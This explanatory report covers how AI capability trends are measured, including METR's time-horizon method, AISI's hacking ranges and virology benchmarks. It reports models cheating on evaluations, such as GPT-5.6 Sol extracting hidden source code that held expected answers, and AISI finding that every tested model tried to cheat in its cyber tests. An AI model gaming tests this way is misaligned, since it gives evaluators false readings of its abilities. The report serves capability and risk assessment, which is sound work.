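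Both companies nonetheless did some of what Sacks asked. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (the effort to make a model do what its developers intend). Amodei said no security incident caused the delay. If the lead over open-weight models is about four months, six weeks is roughly a third of it, so the delay was a substantial concession unless Anthropic had other reasons for it.

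The voluntary steps are still much smaller than the ones Amodei wants the law to require. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, while Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days.

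## How is a trend measured across model generations?

Comparing model generations requires a measure that can keep rising as models improve. Scores on a fixed set of questions can hardly rise any further once models answer nearly all of them correctly. METR, a US non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own, instead measures tasks by how long they take skilled humans. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) calls the resulting graph the most famous chart in AI.

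Task length matters to the argument about danger because a model that can only do two-minute jobs needs a person to plan the work and connect the pieces, while a model that can do a two-day job needs much less help.

### From tasks to a curve

METR starts with a set of tasks. The January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers.

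METR then times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, according to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

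Next, METR runs each model on every task several times. The model needs software that gives it tools and passes back the results. METR tries out setups for this software on a small, separate set of tasks and picks one that suits the model, because it aims for comparable effort across models rather than identical software. Reviewers later check suspicious runs for cheating.

The choice of testing software affects the measured time horizon somewhat. METR (2026) changed testing systems in January and ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Such differences matter when ranking two similar models, but they are small compared with the roughly ninetyfold growth in the series since GPT-4.

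METR now has a list of passes and failures for each model, and fits an S-shaped logistic curve to it:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the model's predicted chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a person, e is the constant 2.718…, and ln is the natural logarithm. METR chooses h and β separately for each model to match its results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives:

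80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, close to the values for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes. The same model's horizon therefore depends heavily on how reliable it has to be.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, which models usually finish several times faster. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, so it doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

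The last step is to compare the horizons with the models' release dates. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log₂ h = a + d ÷ D

Here d is the release date in days, a is a constant, and D is the doubling time. Every D days, log₂ h rises by one, so h doubles.

### A doubling time by hand

In METR's January table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later on 24 November 2025, has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled log₂(320 ÷ 60), or about 2.4, times, which is one doubling about every 113 days.

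An estimate from two models is sensitive to error in either measurement. METR's 95% intervals run from 32 to 106 minutes for the earlier model and from 170 to 729 minutes for the later one. The doubling time is about 400 days if measured from the top of the first interval to the bottom of the second, and about 60 days if measured from the bottom of the first to the top of the second. The real uncertainty is smaller than this range, because the errors are unlikely to fall at opposite extremes and a badly chosen task tends to affect both models in the same way. The remaining uncertainty is still a good reason to fit a line through many models, as METR does.

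The result then depends on which models the line includes:

| Models included | METR's doubling time | Growth per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

If growth sped up around 2024, a trend line starting in 2019 averages the slower and faster years, while one starting in 2024 covers only the faster years. The later start gives a better idea of the current pace but rests on fewer models, so one unusual release can shift the trend. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the middle doubling-time estimate but none for the 89-day estimate. People can accurately quote METR's 89-day figure to alarm others or its 196-day figure to reassure them. Over a year, a five-hour time horizon would grow to about 86 hours if it doubled every 89 days, or about 18 hours if it doubled every 196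 days.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. On largely the same models, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The shorter doubling time therefore reflects the change in tasks rather than faster progress in the models.

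### Corrections and the top of the scale

In March 2026, METR (2026) explained a mistake it had just fixed in its curve-fitting program. The program had penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If it lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the doubling time calculated above would be 130 days instead of 113.

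The same analysis found that estimates for the best models had become very sensitive to details. In one check, the analyst scored Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because its occasional failures on trivial tasks had flattened the curve and removing them made the curve drop more steeply. In another check, leaving out METR's public tasks cut the horizon to about 7 hours, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public research tasks.

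Lee notes that METR's published interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Measurement became even less reliable with the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added an early version in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of those tasks is longer than 30 hours, so few were hard enough for the model to fail. Its successes could show that its time horizon was long, but the tasks could barely establish an upper limit. Researchers call this saturation, which happens when models score so high that a test no longer distinguishes between them.

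OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June, because it cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to a task. METR (2026) calculated its 50% horizon in three ways:

- Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual rule, gives about 11 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40.
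- Discarding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
- Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours.

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. The lowest and highest differ by more than four and a half doublings, so changing only the scoring rule can shift the result by as much as 13 to 20 months of progress would at the rates METR fitted for recent years.

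Many of the plausible corrections would shorten the 50% horizons of recent models, so sceptics are right to distrust the latest figures. But halving a horizon removes only one doubling, and the rise from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes is about six and a half doublings. The errors are therefore far too small to account for the growth, though they make it hard to say how capable the newest model is or whether growth has accelerated.

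### Is 50% too low a bar?

After METR published the Mythos estimate, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the 50% success standard was arbitrary. He argued that requiring a success rate of 80% or 95% would leave plenty of room for improvement on the existing tasks, and that reliability has always been the main problem with generative AI. He also pointed out that recent gains may owe a lot to tools such as code interpreters, in which case they don't show that larger models will keep improving. A year earlier, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had criticised how METR conceived and built its test.

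One of the original paper's authors had already answered much of this in a January post for METR (2026). Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in well under 1% of them. METR has only 228 tasks in total. It reports 80% horizons, which have grown at a very similar rate to the 50% ones, and expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. The similarity is weaker support than it seems, because METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, and the author concedes that the two are not fully independent.

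Marcus's objection is strong if the question is whether a company can rely on a model to do its accounts. It is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because someone trying to break into a network may be able to fail several times and still get in, so a 50% success rate could be enough. But repeated attempts would not have helped on the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 always failed, and in a real network each failure might alert the defenders.

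### The human times

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on contrived tasks and on a very small, biased sample of people from its own circles. Measured human times are scarcest for long tasks. METR has them for only five of the 31 tasks it thinks would take a person eight hours or more.

METR found considerable noise in the human task times. About 80% of individual attempts by people fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. METR argues that the growth rate can still be measured despite this noise. If every human time were twice its true value, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. Because the task lengths span a roughly ten-thousandfold range, even an error that grew with length would have little effect on the long-run trend.

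But errors in the estimated task times could have a large effect on the recent acceleration. Suppose METR had overestimated how long only the long tasks take, and this had doubled Claude Opus 4.5's horizon without affecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The true rise would then be from 60 minutes to 160, a doubling time of about 193 days, almost exactly the long-run rate. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this possibility. An error of that size would not be unusual for estimated times, so we can't conclude from the January figures alone that progress sped up in 2025.

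### Work outside the test

The series covers mostly software, and a model that is good at programming may be useless elsewhere. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks, including ones for self-driving and for operating a computer. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed greatly in length. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Some of the data were less reliable than in the original study. The results suggest that improvement is not limited to software, but nobody can convert a 12-hour software horizon into a horizon for laboratory biology. The evidence for hacking is more direct, since AISI calculates separate doubling times for cyber tasks.

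Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they don't involve colleagues, unclear goals or years of knowledge about a company's code. METR accepts this and says a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. It has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

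In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, he calculated horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure in the models' favour. A projection of METR's series gave a horizon 33 times longer than the one he calculated for OpenAI. Part of the difference comes from the human baselines, since a specialist who knows the code may finish up to ten times faster than METR's contractors.

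A constant gap would not affect the doubling time. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's recent rates, models would reach a given horizon in real work 15 to 22 months after reaching it on the test. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the projection did. If he is right, METR's graph overstates both the level of useful capability and how fast it is improving. However, employees may give better models harder jobs, which would hide some of the improvement in the company data. Researchers use a fixed task set to avoid this problem.

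### Newer measures

METR has been looking for ways to measure progress beyond the top of its scale. One is the expenditure horizon, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which a person and a model produce the same amount of improvement. The model is cheaper than the person only below that budget. METR tried this measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that a 1% speed-up costs about $2,500 when people do the work. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%, and the highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. The newer models therefore improved on a test that has no maximum score, but the gains so far are small.

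METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September on five tasks relevant to AI research, including a version of the same contest with a limited budget and an exercise in judging conceptual arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's latest results on how well public models do this kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit Marcus's suspicion that the original graph covers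 the work AI is best at.

Another approach is to combine many benchmarks into one index. METR used Anthropic's internal index to study the company's progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the index had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This supports an acceleration without using human task times, but it applies to only one company, and outsiders can't fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

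### Forecasts made beforehand

Someone who fits a curve to past results can choose the start date, the tasks and the shape of the curve after seeing the data. Doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days are available, and one of them is likely to suit almost any argument. A forecast recorded before the results are known is a stronger test because its author can't adjust it to fit them.

METR's original paper can serve as such a forecast. In March 2025 it reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace since 2024, which METR elsewhere put at about four months. Over the next nine months, a seven-month doubling time would have multiplied the best horizon by 2.4 and a four-month one by 4.8. According to the author's January post, it grew about sixfold. If the original trend had fit past models only by chance, there would have been no reason for new models to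 keep following it, let alone exceed it. However, METR both made the prediction and ran the test, and mentioning two rates made the prediction easier to meet. The long-run trend reaches tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030, which will be a harder test.

Forecasts by people outside METR are therefore useful. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected predictions from AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptionally good forecasting records). Both groups underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters generally expected slower progress than the experts did. For example, the median expert expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, but models reached gold-medal level in July 2025. If hype had inflated these forecasts,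 AI progress should have fallen short of them.

Flaws in a benchmark affect forecasts of its scores. If a test overstates new models' abilities, an expert can judge those abilities correctly and still underestimate the scores.

Other forecasters have overestimated the pace of progress. Naam recalls that in the fast scenario of *AI 2027*, published in 2025, models could by late 2026 do software tasks that take people months. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recently used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best available models can do tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. That is about a quarter of a working month, so the scenario was too fast even by this generous estimate.

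## What do repeated tests show about hacking?

AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, and its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 of them. Models' success rate on the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by late 2025.

These tasks are capture-the-flag exercises. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system with a security weakness, and the model has to find and exploit the weakness to retrieve the flag. The submitted flag is either right or wrong, so nobody has to judge the quality of the answer. The institute sorts the tasks into four levels by how much experience a person would typically need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 70 tasks that the institute uses to compare models over time: 18 for people with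 a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with ten or more years of experience.

The skill labels vary somewhat between studies. In the Trends Report an apprentice has less than a year's experience, while in the later study it's one to three years. This affects how impressive a 50% score sounds, but not the trend, as long as old and new models are tested on the same tasks.

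The rise is also unlikely to be luck. The institute usually ran each model ten times on each task, but the number of tasks matters more than the number of runs, because repeating one task is weak evidence of how the model would do on others. The rise was about 40 percentage points, while a score of 50% on 25 tasks has a margin of error of at most about 20 points either way.

Progress on the hardest tasks came later. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Some of that difference could come from more generous testing. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt on these tasks, and its published comparison at that budget goes back only to August 2025.

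AISI found that every model it checked had tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, a problem that also distorted METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. If the newest models cheated in 14% of their apprentice-level runs and all of those runs were counted as successes, recounting them as failures would lower the score by 14 points, and most of the rise would remain. AISI also found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, so cheating is a poor explanation for a trend.

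### From eight months to 4.7

AISI also uses METR's method to convert the results into time horizons, meaning the length of task a model completes half the time. In the Trends Report, the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. The institute called this doubling time an upper bound, so the true growth may have been faster.

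By February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen from eight months to 4.7 months. AISI published the figure in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which measures the horizon at 80% success and begins in late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. The shorter doubling time raises the implied growth from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold a year.

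The earlier data went back to 2023, and the later fit left those years out. The later start probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates, as it does in METR's series, so the difference doesn't mean that progress suddenly sped up.

The 4.7-month estimate does not depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software tasks over the same period. But both estimates rely partly on guesses about how long the tasks would take people. AISI had timed people on just over a third of its cyber tasks, and had only a few timings for the longest ones.

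Two models then exceeded both trends. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest tasks, which take a specialist eight hours or more, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. The institute put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the previous autumn, at 16 minutes.

Six tasks are very few, though. A model that solves only 61% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of solving all six (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The longest task takes 12 hours, so the test also can't show at what length these models would start to fail. The institute therefore said that the two models might be an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and did not claim that the doubling time had shortened again.

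All these runs had a limit of 2.5 million tokens and used simple software. This guards against better tools raising the score of an unchanged model, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo. But the scores understate what the newest models can do. GPT-5.5 solved the sixth long task every time once the institute removed the limit. Recent models gain the most from higher token limits, so this limit probably also makes the trend look slower than a higher one would. AISI later confirmed that raising such limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move.

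### The Last Ones

In The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range, a model also has to keep track of what has worked and recover from dead ends. The model starts with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections, and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones so that a model gets credit for partial progress.

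The completion counts below come from AISI's study of doubling times and its evaluation of Mythos Preview. The 95% intervals use the Wilson method, a standard method for small samples.

| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full attacks completed | Plausible range for the true completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
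| GPT-5.5 | not stated | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | not stated | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

Ten attempts per model are too few to show that the last column of successes is a steady climb. The intervals for three and six successes overlap a great deal, but overlap alone doesn't prove that two rates are the same, so it helps to compare the counts directly. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, the later version would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. Even the step from Opus 4.6 to the first Mythos version could be luck on this measure, since Mythos would get all three successes about 11% of the time if the models were equally good.

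Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between Opus 4.6 and the later Mythos version. If the two models were equally good, all six successes would go to Mythos about once in 185 times. So the counts establish progress over the whole period, though they don't establish it for each stage.

Other results support the smaller improvements. The first Mythos version got six steps further than Opus 4.6 on average. Step counts include progress made in failed attempts, which completion counts leave out, but they are an uneven measure because one hard step can stop a model that would have found the next five easy. The later version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and no model had completed it before. The first version had got stuck on the office computers it needed to get through to reach that equipment.

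Both versions had the same product name, but the later one was a newer checkpoint, a copy of the model saved later in its development. A series that records one result per named model can therefore miss improvement between releases, or show a release as having an ability that only a later version had.

Different token budgets complicate the longer comparison. On this range, the institute gave older models such as GPT-4o at most 10 million tokens and gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview up to 100 million, so comparing final step counts would credit the newer models with the effect of the extra budget. To avoid this, the institute plots steps completed against tokens spent, which allows a comparison at 10 million. Every model it tested kept making progress as its budget grew, so no single step count is a model's limit.

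AISI treats its ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has so few of them. When a model stalls on a range, the step count also can't be used to tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long task. The difference may not matter much for predicting harm, since an attacker needs both the skill and the ability to stay on track, but it does matter for predicting how soon the next model will get further. A model that only lost track may need just a bigger budget or better software.

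The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 as nearly completing the whole of The Last Ones simulation by the summer of 2026. Telling the next models apart required a harder range.

### Zero Energy

The institute spent five months building a simulated company with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the security design. The simulated company has separate corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated computer for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on its machines.

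In The Last Ones, experts had put weaknesses in the network and arranged them into a route, so a model that succeeded had found something its testers already knew was there. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no intentionally planted route, so the models had to discover one. A success there is therefore more informative. If every model had failed, though, the result would have been hard to interpret, because there might have been no route to find.

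The models got an objective and no hints. They had no login details and no internet connection, and had to recover a scrambled form of one administrator's password in the research system. Help Net Security gives the typical time and cost of the successful runs:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
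| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The lower limit of about 78% calculated earlier for GPT-6.2 Astra is a one-sided 95% confidence limit. The same calculation gives about 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Mathur reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Counting that run as a failure would reduce the model's lower limit to about 66%.

The contrast with Sol is very unlikely to be luck. If Sol had made only three attempts and was as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that all three failures would be Sol's and all twelve successes the newer model's would be 1 in 455. If Sol had failed more than three times, the chance would be even smaller.

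Sol completed almost all of The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy, so the new range is harder, at least for that model. But nobody can put the two ranges on a single scale, and a claim such as "models went from 30% to 100% in eight months" would compare scores on different tests.

Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so success rates can't be used to tell them apart. The newer model was almost three times as fast and cost about 60% less. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Zero Energy was already saturated as a pass-or-fail test for the newest models when the institute published its results.

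The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra had come out in September. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian account of the institute's statement, adds that the institute had raised its forecasts of cyber progress throughout the year and that the models still exceeded them.

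A failed forecast can mean that the models were better than expected or that the test was easier than its builders thought. The faulty router may have made this test easier, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Sol failed too and the institute's earlier forecasts were also too low.

### Was the comparison between the models fair?

The test's simplifications, such as the small network, the lack of human defenders and the narrow goal, were the same for all three models. They therefore do little to undermine the finding that the Astra models are better than Sol at this task, though they limit how far it applies to real companies. AISI also disabled the cyber safeguards on each model, so Sol did not fail because it refused to attack.

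The router is harder to classify. The mistake let a model reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the network's outer edge. Mathur quotes the institute's admission that this was "a position of assumed compromise". If all three models could use the opening, the comparison was fair in that they faced the same test. But a model still had to work out how to use it. If the Astra models did and Sol didn't, that one discovery could explain most of the difference between zero and 100%. With the router fixed, the Astra models might have failed as well, or might have found a slower way in.

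The next version of the institute's test should help to answer this. The institute will strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and run the test from both outside and inside it. The December result is best read as a test of what the models can do after somebody has got them into the network.

The age of the software could also have favoured the newest model. The simulated machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Published fixes often reveal what was broken, so the training data of a later model might describe flaws that an earlier one had to discover. This could help explain why GPT-6.2 Astra was faster than its predecessor. It is less likely to explain the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Sol, because GPT-6 Astra came out that September.

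SpecterOps helped to build this test of OpenAI's models and has a commercial interest in the result. It announced in June that it would work with OpenAI, through the company's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, to bring AI security tools to customers (SpecterOps, 2026), so it stands to gain if people find those models impressive. Leaking the network's design to OpenAI would invalidate the result, but the partnership isn't evidence of a leak. The institute ran the test and the NCSC took part in the review, so the result doesn't depend on SpecterOps's word.

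The biggest remaining weakness is that the tests used only one network. On a different one, Sol might do better or the Astra models worse. The natural remedy is for someone else to run tests on other targets.

### Irregular's tests

Irregular, a commercial company that tests AI models' hacking ability, compared two of the same models on its own tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharp increase in ability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which also solved a scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. On short, single-skill challenges the average success rates were:

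| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Two models barely make a series, and Irregular isn't wholly independent of the British institute, since they have done joint research on token budgets. But Irregular uses different tasks, so a fault in Zero Energy's router can't have affected its results.

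The pattern fits the institute's findings. Sol was already good at the individual skills, so the short challenges left little room for improvement. The models differed more when they had to combine those skills, as in Zero Energy. A company that looked only at the 94% and 100% scores would have concluded that little had changed.

Evasion hardly changed, and Zero Energy tested it least. An attacker who wants to stay inside a guarded network has to avoid being noticed. If Irregular's evasion challenges resemble that problem, the newer model is much better at breaking into unguarded networks but about as likely as the old one to get caught in a guarded one. The improvement would still be real, but it would matter less in practice.

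Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it had not successfully attacked any fully hardened target. GPT-6 Astra can beat Zero Energy, a network that AISI built and also calls hardened, so the two testers evidently use the word differently. Zero Energy had a careful design and some strong protections, but AISI had to switch off one set of Windows security features because it worked badly on the simulated machines, and the router gave away part of the outer defence.

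### What the NCSC made of it

A real attacker would have to get past the safeguards and monitoring on the public models, find a way into the network, and then evade its security team or finish before the team could stop the attack. Zero Energy did not penalize a model for repeatedly setting off alarms. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace, real defenders would have had more than 15 hours to notice the attack.

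In other ways, the simulated network was harder to attack than a real one. It had no employees who might open the wrong attachment, and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that large organisations accumulate. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays reporting by the Guardian, the NCSC thought the test network was probably better protected than many real corporate ones. Mathur calls the same network weakly defended. Both descriptions are partly right, because the network was strongly configured but nobody was guarding it.

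Running the model cost $168 for a typical success, which would not stop many attackers from trying again on another company. This low cost bears on the number of attempts, a part of the earlier accounting of harm that the test did not otherwise measure. The need for access to an unrestricted model and the risk of detection would limit attackers more than the cost.

The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, on the same day as the test results. Haigh warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably defeat any hardened organisation, but he also wrote that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some British companies' networks on their own. Help Net Security reports that he based this assessment of British networks on the security practices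 the centre commonly sees.

Haigh's claim is an expert's judgement, not a measurement. "Some share" could be 1% or 30%, and the success rate on one unguarded network can't narrow it down. But his claim is much easier to satisfy than the one he rejected, because it requires only that some companies protect themselves worse than the simulated one did and fail to notice the intrusion in time.

He told organisations to regard any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also advised them to install security fixes within hours instead of days, monitor their networks continuously, and take old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. According to Engadget, Haigh said none of this advice was new, only more urgent. The same measures hinder human attackers, so the case for them doesn't depend on Zero Energy being a fair model of a British company.

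## What do repeated tests show about biology, self-replication and persuasion?

AISI tested hacking by giving models a simulated network and letting them attack it. Nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so researchers test the parts that are safe, such as what a model knows about laboratory methods, how well it plans an experiment, and whether it helps beginners with harmless laboratory work. Models now do very well on test questions, but the largest laboratory trial found that they gave the people using them little or no benefit.

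### Questions that experts get wrong

AISI uses two private question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on experimental design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. Human experts scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. In 2022, models scored about 40% lower than the biology experts. A model first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models were up to 60% ahead. Their lead in chemistry was nearly as large.

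These percentages are relative to the experts' score. In absolute terms, the best biology score rose from about 23% to about 61% in three years. AISI counted several years in biosecurity policy as equivalent to a doctorate, so some of the experts may have spent little time in a laboratory. This affects the claim that models have overtaken experts, but not the rise in the models' own scores.

The non-profit SecureBio built a harder and more practical test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Each question describes a laboratory problem, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions, and other experts reviewed them without knowing who wrote them. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left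 322.

Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio had matched to their own specialities. Its published scores for models are much higher:

| Model | Date | VCT score | Share of the experts it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | April 2026 | 52.0% | all |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | all |

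An average of 22.1% seems implausibly low for specialists answering questions about their own work. SecureBio says the answer key records a consensus among several virologists, which one virologist working alone often misses. Models have learned from the whole field's writings and are better at reproducing that consensus. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* puts the latest models about level with teams of top virologists. A model therefore outperforms a specialist working alone, but may not outperform one who can consult colleagues.

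The scores are still rising, but more slowly than before. The ten-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3 took about six months, and the next ten points took another 14 months. The remaining questions may be harder. Some answers in the key may also be wrong, since SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, and a better model would lose marks for answering those questions correctly.

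The rise is clear over a longer period. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 ten times each on eight tests. The best score on the text-only VCT questions more than quadrupled.

### Comparing the scores

Scores under the same name don't always refer to the same test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which a developer published in November, uses only the VCT questions without pictures. It leaves out 172 of the 279 questions it describes as the full test, while SecureBio's original test had 322. Hindustan Times gives scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models, although SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5's 52% was the highest it had measured. The higher scores may come from a different selection of questions or a different setup, so they shouldn't go on the same graph as SecureBio's.

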